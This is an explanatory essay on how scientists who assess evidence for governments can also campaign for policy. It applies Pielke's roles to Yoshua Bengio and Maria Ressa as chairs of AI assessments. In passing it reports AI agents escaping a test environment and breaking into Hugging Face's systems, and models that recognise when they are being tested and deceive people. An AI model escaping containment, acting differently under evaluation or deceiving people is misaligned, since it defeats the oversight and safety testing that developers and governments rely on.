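# Honest brokers and issue advocates: AI scientists who assess evidence for governments and also campaign for limits

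## Four roles for scientists who advise governments

Governments that must make decisions about technical subjects, such as drug safety, climate change or artificial intelligence (AI), often ask scientists what researchers know. One common way to do this is a scientific assessment, an official review in which experts evaluate existing research without running new experiments. They decide how much weight each published study deserves and report where researchers agree and disagree, in a form officials can use.

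Two international assessments now cover AI. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which covers general-purpose AI, or systems that can perform many kinds of task. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the Safety Report and has co-chaired the UN panel since March 2026. He also campaigns in his own name for limits on AI development. Whether a scientist should do both depends on what scientific advisers are for. Scholars of science policy developed most of the vocabulary for that question in arguments over climate change, years before governments asked for assessments of AI.

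### Relevant to policy, but not prescriptive

The usual model for an assessment is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Its members are national governments, and thousands of scientists contribute to its reports. The IPCC (2010) gave its goal as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" information. An assessment is policy-relevant if it covers what governments have to decide about, which for the IPCC includes the physical science, the effects of warming, and the options for adapting to it or limiting it. It would be prescriptive if its authors told governments which option to take. Under the IPCC's (1998) principles, reports should be neutral about policy, though their authors may deal objectively with facts that bear on particular policies. IPCC authors may therefore estimate what a carbon tax would do to emissions and household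 bills, but may not write that governments should adopt one.

The rule came out of a political dispute. *Policy Relevance and Neutrality*, Mahony's history of the idea at the IPCC, describes how one of the panel's working groups debated policy alternatives during its first round of work, from 1988 to 1990. Several developing countries were unhappy with this because participants from richer countries outnumbered their own. Governments moved the bargaining to a separate negotiating committee in 1990, and the IPCC increasingly described itself as a scientific body.

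People still disagree about where relevance ends and prescription begins. For the IPCC's 2001 report, scientists drew the "burning embers" diagram, in which blurred bands of colour show how the effects worsen as the temperature rises. They meant it to help policymakers judge for themselves how much warming counts as dangerous. A reviewer for the US government thought even this came too close to prescription, while other reviewers thought the diagram too cautious about when the danger would begin. Mahony concludes that scientists and governments have to keep renegotiating the line, and some critics go further and doubt that any assessment can be neutral.

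Both AI assessments have adopted the rule. In *Terms of reference and modalities*, the UN General Assembly (2025) asked its panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) likewise state in the second edition of the Safety Report that they make no specific policy recommendations. But a panel could follow the rule either by supplying only facts or by setting out a dozen courses of action with the costs of each. Distinguishing these approaches requires more precise terms.

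### Pielke's two questions

The most familiar set of roles comes from *The Honest Broker* (2007) by Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist at the University of Colorado who has long worked on climate and disaster policy. He sorted scientific advisers by how they would answer two questions, one about science and one about democracy. A critical review in *American Scientist* (2008) describes both questions.

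The question about science is how knowledge informs decisions. In the "linear model", people must first agree on the facts, which then guide policy and sometimes leave only one option. In the "stakeholder model", science that informs policy is not free of values, and the people who will use it should have some say in what scientists study and how.

Pielke thinks the linear model is usually false. In *When Scientists Politicize Science* (2006), he tested it against the dispute over *The Skeptical Environmentalist*, a 2001 book in which the Danish statistician Bjørn Lomborg argued that environmental problems are less severe than campaigners claim. On forests, Lomborg and his critics disagreed about the science but agreed about what to do, so they did not need to agree on the facts to agree on policy. On climate, they largely agreed about the science but disagreed about the Kyoto Protocol, the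 1997 treaty on cutting emissions, so the facts did not determine the policy. Two cases from one controversy are enough to show that the linear model does not always hold, but they do not show how often it fails.

Pielke describes two answers to the question of how democracy turns many people's wishes into decisions. He names the first after James Madison, the fourth US president. On this view, democracy works through competition among interest groups, and scientists who enter politics use their knowledge to help one group or another, as any citizen may. He names the second after E. E. Schattschneider, a twentieth-century American political scientist. On this view, experts serve democracy by making the choices clear so that the public and its representatives can decide among them.

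Two answers to each question give four roles:

| | Democracy as competing interests (Madison) | Democracy as choice among options that experts clarify (Schattschneider) |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear model of science** | Pure scientist | Science arbiter |
| **Stakeholder model of science** | Issue advocate | Honest broker |

A pure scientist publishes findings and takes no part in how anyone uses them. A science arbiter answers decision-makers' factual questions but expresses no view on what they should do. An issue advocate argues for one policy or a narrow set of policies. An honest broker sets out or widens the range of policy options and leaves the choice to others. Pielke presents these as ideal types, which real advisers only approximate. He doubts that the pure scientist exists, since the people who pay for research nearly always expect it to be useful.

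### Where to eat dinner

Pielke illustrates the roles with an imagined example in *Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics*, the opening chapter of the book. A visitor to town wants somewhere to eat, and the reader, who lives there, counts as the expert.

A local who acts as a pure scientist gives the visitor the *Dietary Guidelines for Americans*, the US government's report on healthy eating. The report may be entirely correct, but it doesn't help the visitor choose a restaurant.

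A science arbiter waits for questions, like a hotel concierge. When Pielke told the story in a talk in Maine in 2015, his example was a local who suggests three or four places that serve lobster on the water (Groening, 2015, *Untangling the collision of science and politics*, a local newspaper report). If the visitor asked for lobster with a view, the local has only checked which restaurants meet the visitor's standard.

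An issue advocate tells the visitor to go to one restaurant. In the Maine version it was McDonald's, and Pielke said the visitor might then wonder whether the local owned shares in the company or had a nephew working there. The advice could still be good, but the visitor has a reason to ask why the local gave it.

An honest broker gives the visitor a list of restaurants, perhaps arranged by location and cuisine. In The Green Pages' *The Honest Broker* (2010), the local also describes each one's strengths and weaknesses, so a broker does exercise judgement. The broker leaves the final choice to the visitor, and that choice depends on the visitor's hunger and budget and on whether anyone in the party dislikes fish. Pielke often compares the role to travel websites such as Expedia. In a later series of essays, *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, he praises them for showing people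 what they could do rather than what they should do.

The word "honest" in "honest broker" can mislead, because it refers to the adviser's commitment to laying out the choices and has little to do with telling the truth. Advisers in all four roles may be truthful, so saying nothing false does not make an issue advocate an honest broker.

Pielke does not think that one role is right for every occasion. He asks readers to picture fifty people in an auditorium who hear that a tornado is coming. They all want to live, so once they know where the storm is and how fast it is moving, they will probably agree on whether to go down to the basement. He then has the same fifty people decide whether their community should permit abortion. More information will not bring them to agreement, because they disagree about values. In a 2007 column later collected in *Pielke's Perspective* (2015), he concluded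 that pure scientists and science arbiters do best where people share values and the uncertainty is manageable. Where values conflict or experts contest the science, which in his view covers most political issues, the useful roles are issue advocate and honest broker.

### Stealth issue advocacy

Pielke has a fifth label, stealth issue advocacy, for when advisers argue for a policy while claiming only to report the science. He credits the phrase to Robert Lackey of the US Environmental Protection Agency. In the restaurant story, a stealth advocate might be a local who owns shares in a salad bar and claims to pass on only nutritional facts, but chooses facts that make the salad bar seem the only acceptable option.

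Pielke does not object to open advocacy. In the book's last chapter, *Making sense of science in policy and politics* (2007), he calls it "a noble role in any democracy", since scientists are citizens and may lend their expertise to a cause like anyone else. People who hear an open advocate know they are hearing one side and can look for the other, but a stealth advocate hides this from them. Stealth advocacy also leaves opponents of the policy with only the science to attack, so a disagreement about values becomes a fight over data. According to *Devaluing Science*, a review of the book in The New Atlantis, Pielke fears that people who watch enough of these fights will come to treat scientific findings as an extension of scientists' politics. Whether the public reacts this way is an empirical question that his definitions cannot settle.

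Pielke's definition of stealth advocacy has changed. In the 2007 column he defined it as narrowing the choices "under the guise" of purely technical advice, which suggests concealment. In *Five Modes of Science Engagement* (2015) he held that the expert's intentions do not matter. Some members of the US National Academy of Sciences had told him that they wanted only to improve public understanding of their subject, without taking sides in the debate. Pielke replied that when people have already politicised an issue, partisans will seize on whatever an expert says about the science, and the result is stealth advocacy. This standard is severe, since a scientist who had hidden nothing could count as a stealth advocate. The narrower sense, in which an adviser presents advocacy as mere reporting, is more useful for judging how a particular scientist has behaved.

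One person can hold different roles on different subjects. Pielke described himself in the same essay as a strong advocate of a carbon tax and of reform at FIFA, football's governing body, while also helping a committee of the US National Research Council with science arbitration and honest brokering. He argues for keeping roles separate when they concern the same subject.

He also expects arbiters and brokers to be committees more often than individuals. Experts often disagree about what the science shows and which actions are possible. Each has biases that make it hard to see an issue from several sides, and hardly anyone knows everything relevant to a policy. A committee whose members differ from one another can partly make up for this, so the choice of members matters. Pielke once had three groups of students each propose a committee to answer factual questions about climate science.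 The groups named 67 candidates in total, and no scientist appeared on more than one list. One group had set out to pick people who would motivate action on climate policy, although advocacy was outside the committee's mandate.

### A minister asks about licensing AI

Suppose a minister is considering whether to require companies to get a license before releasing the most powerful AI models. The scientists advising her could take any of the four roles, or the stealth version.

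A pure scientist studies whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them, publishes the result, and never contacts the ministry. The paper may matter a great deal to the ministry's decision, but someone else will have to notice its relevance.

A science arbiter waits for the minister's questions. If she asks whether tests before release reliably catch dangerous abilities, the arbiter can cite Bengio and colleagues, who found in February 2026 that such testing had become harder because models more often distinguished tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. If she asks what companies already do, the arbiter can say that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and that most efforts to manage the risks remained voluntary. If she asks whether she should bring in licensing, the arbiter declines to answer.

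An issue advocate does answer. One might urge her to license the models because companies cannot be left to judge their own products, while another might urge her not to because only the largest companies could afford the paperwork. A scientist who wants her to ban the models outright is also an issue advocate.

An honest broker gives a minister a list of policy options for AI. She could rely on companies' voluntary frameworks, require companies to publish those frameworks and report serious incidents, order independent audits, license every model above a capability threshold, or pause development. The broker might add an option she had not considered, such as compulsory insurance. For each option, the broker explains what it would probably achieve, what its drawbacks would be, how strong the evidence is, and who would bear the consequences if the evidence is wrong. The minister then has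 to decide how much delay she will accept to reduce the risk, which experts cannot determine for her through research.

A stealth issue advocate wants a particular answer and presents it as a finding. A supporter of licensing might tell an official that the science shows licensing is necessary, while an opponent might say the science is too uncertain to justify any new law. Research can show how uncertain the evidence is, but how much certainty a government should demand before acting is a judgement about whether it would be worse to act needlessly or to fail to act when needed.

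On these definitions, a report that supplies facts but no options is science arbitration, even if its authors carefully avoid taking sides. Pielke made the same point about the IPCC in 2006. The panel had projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8 degrees Celsius by 2100. Its authors could explain what that range meant and how they had reached it, but in his view they did not say how it bore on the choice between courses of action, so officials who wanted to know had to ask advocates.

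The Safety Report mostly belongs in the same category. It describes what AI systems can do, the risks they pose and techniques for managing those risks. The chapters on managing risk come closest to honest brokering, because a minister could use them to develop options. To act as honest brokers on her question, Bengio and colleagues would have to compare the likely effects of licensing and its alternatives. The rule against prescribing would allow this, since they could compare licensing with audits and recommend neither.

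## AI scientists who both assess evidence and campaign for limits

A scientist who leads a neutral assessment while publicly campaigning for policies on the same subject has a dual role, and Yoshua Bengio is the clearest case in AI. He publicly called for advanced AI to be licensed in November 2023, in the week the British government chose him to lead the Safety Report. He did so again at the UN Security Council in September 2026, six months after he became co-chair of the UN panel. Neither the report nor the panel may recommend licensing or any other policy.

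### Two bodies that may not recommend policy

On 1 November 2023, the countries at the Bletchley Park summit committed to building a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the time. The next day Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced that Bengio would lead a "state of the science" report. Bengio had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and had recently become one of the best-known scientists warning about AI.

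*Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK to Chair*, an announcement from Mila, the Montreal AI institute he founded, sets out the terms of the job. He and a group of academics were to summarise the best existing research on the capabilities and risks of frontier models. They were to produce no new material and make no "policy or regulatory recommendations", though governments could use the report when making policy. Britain would supply the secretariat, and representatives of the participating countries would sit on an advisory panel.

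The IPCC was the model for the project, and some countries with large resource industries had reportedly lobbied to weaken the IPCC's conclusions. Hemmadi (2023), in *Bengio backs creation of Canadian AI safety institute, will deliver landmark report*, reported that Bengio feared similar pressure. Bengio thought his six-month deadline might leave little room for interference.

The first full edition came out in January 2025, an interim update in October 2025 and the second full edition in February 2026. By then the subject had widened from frontier models to general-purpose AI. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy economies) each nominated one representative to the second edition's advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed under Bengio's leadership and had full discretion over the content, so governments could advise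 on the text but not control it. Bengio's last documented term as chair ended on 31 March 2026, the same month he became co-chair of the UN panel.

The UN panel has a broader subject. Under General Assembly resolution 79/325, of 26 August 2025, it covers the opportunities of AI as well as the risks and impacts, but only outside the military domain. Besides its annual report, the panel can publish shorter "thematic briefs" on fast-moving issues. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) says that UN staff support the panel without directing its scientific work, and that the UN neither reviews nor approves its findings. The panel's co-chairs also brief the General Assembly, whose president, Annalena Baerbock, told a United Nations meeting that these updates could take place up to twice a year.

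The 40 members serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments. That does not settle whether a co-chair is speaking for the panel or for himself, and he may do both on the same day.

The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took their seats in February 2026 and wrote their *Preliminary Report* in about a month and a half. The report, released on 1 July, has findings in seven areas, from the science of AI to child safety and the economy. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel timed the report for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum where governments discuss what to do about AI. The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and the next annual report is due before the second one, in New York in May 2027.

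The UN therefore made one body responsible for evidence and another for policy. Bengio and his co-chair, Maria Ressa, support the split because they think recommendations would politicise the evidence. The ban on recommendations applies to the panel's publications, as it does to the Safety Report, and Bengio has made his own recommendations elsewhere.

### From open letters to licences

Bengio had campaigned on AI before he became chair. By November 2023 he had signed at least three open letters about AI, which Hemmadi listed. The signatories of one, from March 2023, wanted developers to pause work on more powerful models. Another, from May 2023, was a short statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories of the third asked for more spending on safety. The British government almost certainly knew his opinions when it appointed him.

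Bengio continued to argue for limits on AI after his appointment. On 3 November 2023, the day after Sunak's announcement, he told Hemmadi in an interview in London that the new report would contain no recommendations, but he also made several of his own. He thought that Canada should set up an institute to test AI models and that governments should license advanced AI. Eight large technology firms had just agreed to let Britain and its partners test their models. Bengio wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that companies would have to show independent scientists working for the government that their products were safe. Companies that could not do so would not get a licence, and those that later misbehaved would lose theirs.

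Canada had attended the summit, and its innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, told Hemmadi that he had not ruled out licensing but would watch what allies did. At the time, Bengio was co-chairing the Canadian government's advisory council on AI and preparing an assessment for many governments, while arguing in the press for a policy that some of them might adopt.

In October 2025, the month of the Safety Report's interim update, Bengio signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement called for a prohibition on developing AI that would far outperform people at nearly all mental tasks, to last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. This goes well beyond licensing, because even a careful company that met a licensing standard would have to wait for scientific and public opinion to change.

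Some of the Safety Report's advisers also campaign. The January 2025 edition listed Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, among its senior advisers. Both warn publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe. Neither leads the assessment, so readers have less reason to treat their opinions as the report's.

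Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, holds a position closer to Bengio's. In September 2025, five months before she joined the UN panel, she announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders. According to Particle News' *Scientists and Nobel laureates urge binding global AI red lines by 2026*, a brief news digest, more than 200 people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates. They wanted a binding international agreement by 2026 that would prohibit, among other things, AI control of nuclear weapons and AI systems that copy themselves. Both co-chairs the UN appointed had therefore publicly supported international limits on the technology they were to assess.

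### The Security Council speech

On 23 September 2026, France, which held the Security Council's presidency that month, convened a Council meeting on AI and international security. Bengio spoke first, followed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

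An incident in July had made the meeting urgent. AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the restricted environment in which OpenAI was testing them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. The UN panel devoted its first thematic brief to the incident and released it on 21 September, two days before the Council met.

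In the panel's press release, co-chair Bengio said that researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control of AI: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. He said all three had now come together in a real system, raising "serious questions" about how developers train AI agents. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat the uncertainty as a sign that people would stay in control.

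Bengio went further at the Council. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, published on his website, he described the same behaviour by AI agents and then told ambassadors that "the dangers are real and imminent", though he added that the future was "uncertain and debated". The rest of the speech was mostly about what governments should do. He argued that no company or country should develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm, and that developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe both to train and to deploy. He said governments should license frontier AI, as they do medicines, aircraft and nuclear power, and should require liability insurance. He also asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and international agreements to guarantee that AI is safe by design.

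At its core, this was the 2023 proposal, which also put the burden of proof on the company. The requirement to prove safety before training was stricter than anything Bengio had described to Hemmadi, who reported only that companies would have to show their products were safe. Bengio also challenged the companies' claim that competition prevents them from slowing down: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can."

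The governments he was addressing disagreed about these proposals. Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, reported that Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, wanted a single set of global standards for safe AI development. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with a "new global governance structure".

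Bengio does not mention the UN panel in his published speech, so he does not separate his proposals from the panel's work. He speaks as a scientist and, towards the end, as a father and grandfather. The ambassadors may still have heard about his post from the Council president, whose introduction would not normally appear in a speaker's own text.

He kept campaigning afterwards. On 8 October 2026, in the essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he urged safety-minded staff to quit the leading laboratories. He was advising employees and made no request of governments, but the essay put him in opposition to companies whose products his panel assesses.

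### How the speakers mark a change of role

On other occasions Bengio has been careful to say whether he is speaking as chair or as a researcher. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview for the launch of the Safety Report's second edition in February 2026, he first discussed the findings as chair, including early signs that some models deceive and cheat. When the conversation turned to whether countries would cooperate, the reporter noted that he had stepped out of the chair's role and was giving his own view as a researcher. Bengio then said that an international agreement was in countries' rational interest, since each would want the others to follow rules, and compared it to the management of nuclear risks. The reporter noted the change of role again when Bengio said he did not know whether anyone would solve the problem of keeping AI's goals in line with people's before AI transformed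 society.

The reporter wrote the words that mark the switch, presumably because of a request or passing remark from Bengio. They let readers of the article tell which opinions are the report's and which are Bengio's. But this depends on the reporter's cooperation, and anyone who sees only the quotation elsewhere will not see those words.

Ressa herself marked when she stopped speaking as a panel chair at the press conference for the UN panel's preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to the UN transcript, which speech-recognition software produced, a Canadian journalist asked what the panel would do if governments and companies ignored it. Ressa replied that the panel gives evidence and options and does not prescribe. Then she said, "This is me speaking not as a panel chair," and told the reporters that if governments failed to act, they would have to take the matter to the public. Within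 a few sentences she was again describing the panel's purpose, though it is unclear exactly where the aside ended.

As co-chair, Bengio mostly kept to the panel's role that day. A reporter from Al Jazeera asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before their release. Bengio declined to answer. "Our role is not to make recommendations," he said. In his own name, he had supported independent checks and licensing for almost three years, and twelve weeks later he would ask the Security Council for both.

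Bengio acknowledged his other role when a reporter from Agence France-Presse suggested that describing the science had not been enough on climate change. He said that he and Ressa were both active in policy discussions outside the UN, because scientists' voices matter there. He did not say which policies he supported, so listeners would have had to look up his opinions to weigh his answers against them.

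In Geneva a few days later, he again spoke as co-chair. *From AI to 'killer robots'*, an article from the UN's information centre in Brussels (UNRIC), quoted him on tests in which frontier models could recognise when they were being tested and could deceive people. He also forecast that AI would keep becoming more intelligent.

### How others describe him

Speakers do not fully control how others describe them. Bengio had also briefed the Security Council by video link on 24 September 2025. Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council, introduced him in its preview, *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), as a professor at the Université de Montréal and as co-president and scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to develop safer AI. He chaired the Safety Report at the time, but the preview did not mention this. The Arms Control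 Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* likewise called him a professor of computer science.

A year later, descriptions of Bengio often put his UN post first. The day before the September 2026 meeting, The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) listed the speakers, citing a French official, and called Bengio "vice-chair of the independent scientific AI panel", which was the wrong rank. A journalist may have added the description, but if it came from the official, the government that had convened the meeting was itself presenting him as a leader of the panel.

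China's state news agency, Xinhua, covered the speech in *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), which introduced him as a leading AI scientist and co-chair of the UN panel. It reported his calls for incident reporting and international agreements but left out licensing. *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026), in Pakistan's The News International, instead introduced him as a Turing Award winner.

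A second article by Stanciuc (2026), *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI*, put Bengio's UN title closest to his policy proposal. The subheading, directly under the headline, began with "The co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI". This was accurate, but a hurried reader could conclude that the panel wanted licences, which it had not said and was not allowed to say.

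Journalists had an obvious reason to mention the panel, since Bengio's UN post was relevant to a UN meeting and he did not hold it in 2025. The change in labels is not evidence that he used the title to gain influence. But it does show that leaving the title out of a speech is a weak way to separate the two roles, because other people will mention it anyway.

### Sorting the statements by role

Pielke's roles describe what an adviser does on a particular occasion, so they fit individual statements better than whole careers. Seven statements by the two co-chairs show how much their roles vary.

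| Date | Statement | Capacity | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2023 | Bengio: governments should license advanced AI | None reported | Issue advocate |
| February 2026 | Bengio: AI's abilities are outpacing efforts to manage the risks, so the ball is with policymakers | Chair of the Safety Report | Doubtful |
| February 2026 | Bengio: an international agreement is in countries' interest | AI researcher | Issue advocate |
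| 1 July 2026 | Bengio: the panel cannot say whether an international body should examine new models | Co-chair of the UN panel | Science arbiter |
| 1 July 2026 | Bengio: AI may speed up its own development, and "we're not ready" | Unclear | Doubtful |
| 1 July 2026 | Ressa: governments should regulate systems more than individual posts | Co-chair of the UN panel | Doubtful |
| 23 September 2026 | Bengio: governments should license frontier AI and require insurance | None in the published text | Issue advocate |

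When Bengio told Transformer that AI's abilities were advancing faster than the means of managing the risks, he was reporting a finding, as a science arbiter would. He then said that this "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers", which anyone would take to mean that governments should act. That rules out leaving matters as they are but favours no other option. It is at most mild issue advocacy, though a minister who thought new rules would do more harm than good would notice that the chair had taken a side.

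The warning on 1 July is harder to classify. Asked about urgency by a South African journalist, Bengio said that companies already use AI to write most of the code for the next generation of AI, and that if this went far enough, each generation might design a better successor faster than people could. He stressed that this was one plausible scenario among several and that he was agnostic about it "as a researcher". Then he said that his role was "to raise a warning here that this could happen and we're not ready". It is unclear which role he meant, because he was at the press conference as co-chair but had just referred to himself as a researcher.

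Bengio's warning would be science arbitration, like the tornado warning in Pielke's auditorium, if governments agreed on what they want to avoid and roughly how much they would give up to avoid it. The exchange between Miliband and Kratsios suggests that they don't agree. "Not ready" also implies a standard of readiness, and how prepared a country should be for an uncertain danger is partly a question of values. Bengio is acting as an arbiter when he says that rapid self-improvement is possible, but he begins to move towards advocacy when he judges that societies are unprepared for it.

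Later in the same United Nations press conference, Bengio said that most countries had no chance of managing the most advanced AI individually, and he invited the audience to draw its own conclusions about the alternatives. A Reuters reporter asked whether it would take some kind of broader initiative. "I didn't say it, but yeah," he replied. His premise was factual, since few countries have the money or the skilled people to build such models. But he had led the audience to a conclusion that he considered himself barred from stating, and then he confirmed it. This example matters little because joint action is such a broad proposal, but using the same technique for a narrower one, such as licensing, would be stealth issue advocacy.

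Ressa came closer to a specific policy. She told reporters that the "most urgent governance shift" was from content moderation, in which platforms or regulators deal with individual posts, to the design of the systems that spread and generate them. She attributed this to the preliminary report and called it the report's strongest "directional claim". If research showed that rules for system design reduce manipulation more effectively than content moderation does, an arbiter could properly report that. But calling one change the most urgent means ranking priorities, and some governments would rank them differently. Her statement fits the narrow definition of stealth advocacy better than anything Bengio said that day, although she was open about the claim being directional.

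She also gave the best example of honest brokering. When asked about urgency, she listed several measures governments could use: independent testing by third parties, national or regional AI safety institutes, technical experts on loan to regulators, and incident reporting. She called these measures "levers" and left the choice to governments. A full honest broker would also have explained the costs and drawbacks of each, and included options for people who want less regulation.

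Audiences did not always notice these distinctions. The Stack, a technology news site, reported from Geneva that the panel had "steered clear of policy recommendations but called for urgent and courageous regulation". Someone who thinks existing law is adequate would consider a call for urgent regulation to be a policy recommendation.

The Security Council speech is easier to classify because Bengio was openly an issue advocate, saying throughout what governments "should" and "must" do. He did not present licensing as a scientific finding, so he was not a stealth advocate on the narrow definition. But an ambassador who knew him as co-chair, and who had received the panel's brief on the same incident two days earlier, could reasonably have wondered whether the proposals were also the panel's.

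## The case for keeping assessment and campaigning apart

An official who cannot tell a panel's findings from its chair's proposals may come to distrust both. In the mid-2000s, Pielke wrote articles about climate change and bioethics that described how this could happen. Later writers on both sides of the question cite him.

### How a political dispute becomes a scientific one

Pielke argues that facts alone rarely settle what a government should do. People who disagree about a policy often disagree about what matters most or who should pay, and on those questions a scientist's opinion counts for no more than anyone else's. A scientist who wants a policy adopted therefore has a reason to say that the science requires it. Pielke thought this had tempted the scientists who attacked Lomborg's book on the environment. In a passage that The New Atlantis quotes, he wrote that an openly political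 attack "would have carried with it far less authority".

When one side claims that science requires a policy, its opponents have to show that the science is wrong. Pielke's example is a 2003 paper in the journal *Climate Research*, which argued that the twentieth-century climate was not unusual compared with the past thousand years. Groups that opposed the Kyoto Protocol called the paper "sound science", and groups that supported the treaty called it "junk science". Pielke was more troubled by the scientists, many of whom judged the paper in line with their positions on Kyoto. One suggested to the US Congress that the paper must be bad because the editor who oversaw its publication had criticised the IPCC and the treaty. The editor of another journal, which published a second version, admitted to following a political agenda "a bit, anyway".

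An official who wants to know whether such a paper is right can now predict each expert's answer from the expert's politics. She and her opponents will probably each consult the experts they already agree with, and the government loses a source of information that both sides once accepted. Some of the scientists may have opposed Kyoto because they already thought the evidence for dangerous warming was weak, so the pattern doesn't prove that politics drove their judgements. But officials can't tell which came first, and Pielke's argument holds even if they only suspect that politics did.

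Pielke also argues that campaigning can keep scientists from other useful work. In the dispute over the ozone layer, some scientists argued for or against regulating chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that were destroying it, while others invented substitutes. The substitutes helped win industry support for regulation. Pielke suggests that if the inventors had joined the argument instead, it might have gone on much longer. This is a thought experiment, and one person can sometimes do both kinds of work. Bengio, for example, campaigns for limits on AI and also founded LawZero to develop safer systems.

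Pielke thinks politicisation does little harm where the options are clear and people have already taken sides, as on abortion, but more where the options are still vague and opinions could change. AI is closer to the second case, because governments are still working out what a licence would require and which models would need one.

### Preferences inside the science

Robert Lackey, the fisheries biologist whom Pielke credits with the phrase "stealth issue advocacy", takes a stricter view. *Science, Scientists, and Policy Advocacy* (Lackey, 2007) argues that scientists should contribute to policy debates, and are obliged to if the public funds their work, but should not promote the policies they prefer. Lackey worries that policy preferences get into the science itself without readers, or even many scientists, noticing. He calls the result "normative science", meaning science developed, presented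 or interpreted on the basis of an assumed and usually unstated policy preference.

Lackey imagines a bird whose population is falling by 5% a year. Scientists can report the fall, but whether anyone should reverse it is a question of policy. They can likewise estimate what removing a dam would do for salmon, but the government isn't obliged to remove it, whatever they find. Clear-cutting makes a forest worse for spotted owls and better for black-tailed deer, so a biologist who calls the forest "degraded" is expressing a preference for the owls. Lackey would have the biologist write that the owl population fell and the deer population rose.

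By this test, Hugging Face's count of the actions taken on its systems by escaped AI agents is a finding. An assessor who called the safeguards against such escapes "inadequate" would also be judging how much risk people should accept.

Lackey's standard is hard to apply because he counts even "inadvertent" support for a policy as advocacy, which could cover almost any warning. Nelson (2009) complained that writers on the subject use "advocacy" for things as different as interpreting facts for managers and making policy decisions. Lackey also bases his claim that normative science is common on his own experience. At the end of the essay, he concedes that scientists may choose to advocate, but says they must make it clear to everyone involved that they have left the scientific role. Bengio roughly met that condition in his interview with Transformer, where the reporter noted each change of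 role, but did not clearly meet it in his speech to the Security Council.

Ulf Büntgen, a geographer at Cambridge, also wants a looser separation than the title of his 2024 paper, *The importance of distinguishing climate science from climate activism*, might suggest. He had no objection to scholars taking public positions on climate. But according to Varsity, a Cambridge student newspaper, he argued that scholars should have no vested interest in how their studies turn out, and worried that some select evidence or blame too much on human-caused warming.

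Büntgen's critics replied in the same journal. *Challenging the neutrality myth in climate science and activism* (van Eck, Messling and Hayhoe, 2024) denied that activism inherently biases research. *The activism responsibility of climate scientists and the value of science-based activism* (2025), by another group, objected that Büntgen had defined neither "science" nor "activism". But if the danger is selective use of evidence, Büntgen's argument gives no reason to object to Bengio's speeches in themselves. A critic would have to show that the assessments Bengio led used evidence selectively.

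### Why the UN panel makes no recommendations

At the press conference on 1 July 2026, Bengio and Ressa defended keeping recommendations out of the panel's report. According to the automatic United Nations transcript, Bengio said that recommendations would make the panel's work "very politicized" and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said the report was "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila" because it prescribed nothing. Mila gave the same reason in its account of the launch.

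This is Pielke's argument applied to AI. If the panel recommended licensing, a government that opposed it would have a motive to dispute the panel's findings on whether safety tests work. If the panel made no recommendation, that government could accept the findings and still refuse to license anything.

Bengio added a more philosophical reason when the Agence France-Presse reporter asked whether the panel should go further. He said that truth and preferences are different, and that mixing them distorts the truth. He cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries, and said that people who had seen it advised the panel to keep science and policy apart.

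Pielke calls a clean separation of facts from values utopian. He thinks that experts who discuss only facts make politicisation more likely, so he would have the panel act as an honest broker instead. The panel avoids making recommendations, but it has still been accused of playing politics. Salvaggio (2026) made that charge within weeks in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, arguing that the panel's definition of AI obscures the people who build it.

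### A neutral panel or a neutral chair

Bengio applies this reasoning to the panel but not to himself, and there is a respectable case for that distinction. In 2005, eleven national science academies wrote to world leaders before the G8 summit at Gleneagles, urging specific action on climate change. Pielke criticised the academies in a column that year, but he described advocacy by an individual scientist as a personal decision. He thought academies that took a side would miss the chance to suggest new options, and that publicly funded institutions should serve everyone. Neither objection applies easily to a chair who speaks for himself, since Bengio's support for licensing does not stop the panel from describing alternatives.

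Pielke also objected that governments consult academies because they trust them not to shape science to fit an agenda. This objection is harder to limit to institutions, because a government's trust in a panel may depend partly on who leads it.

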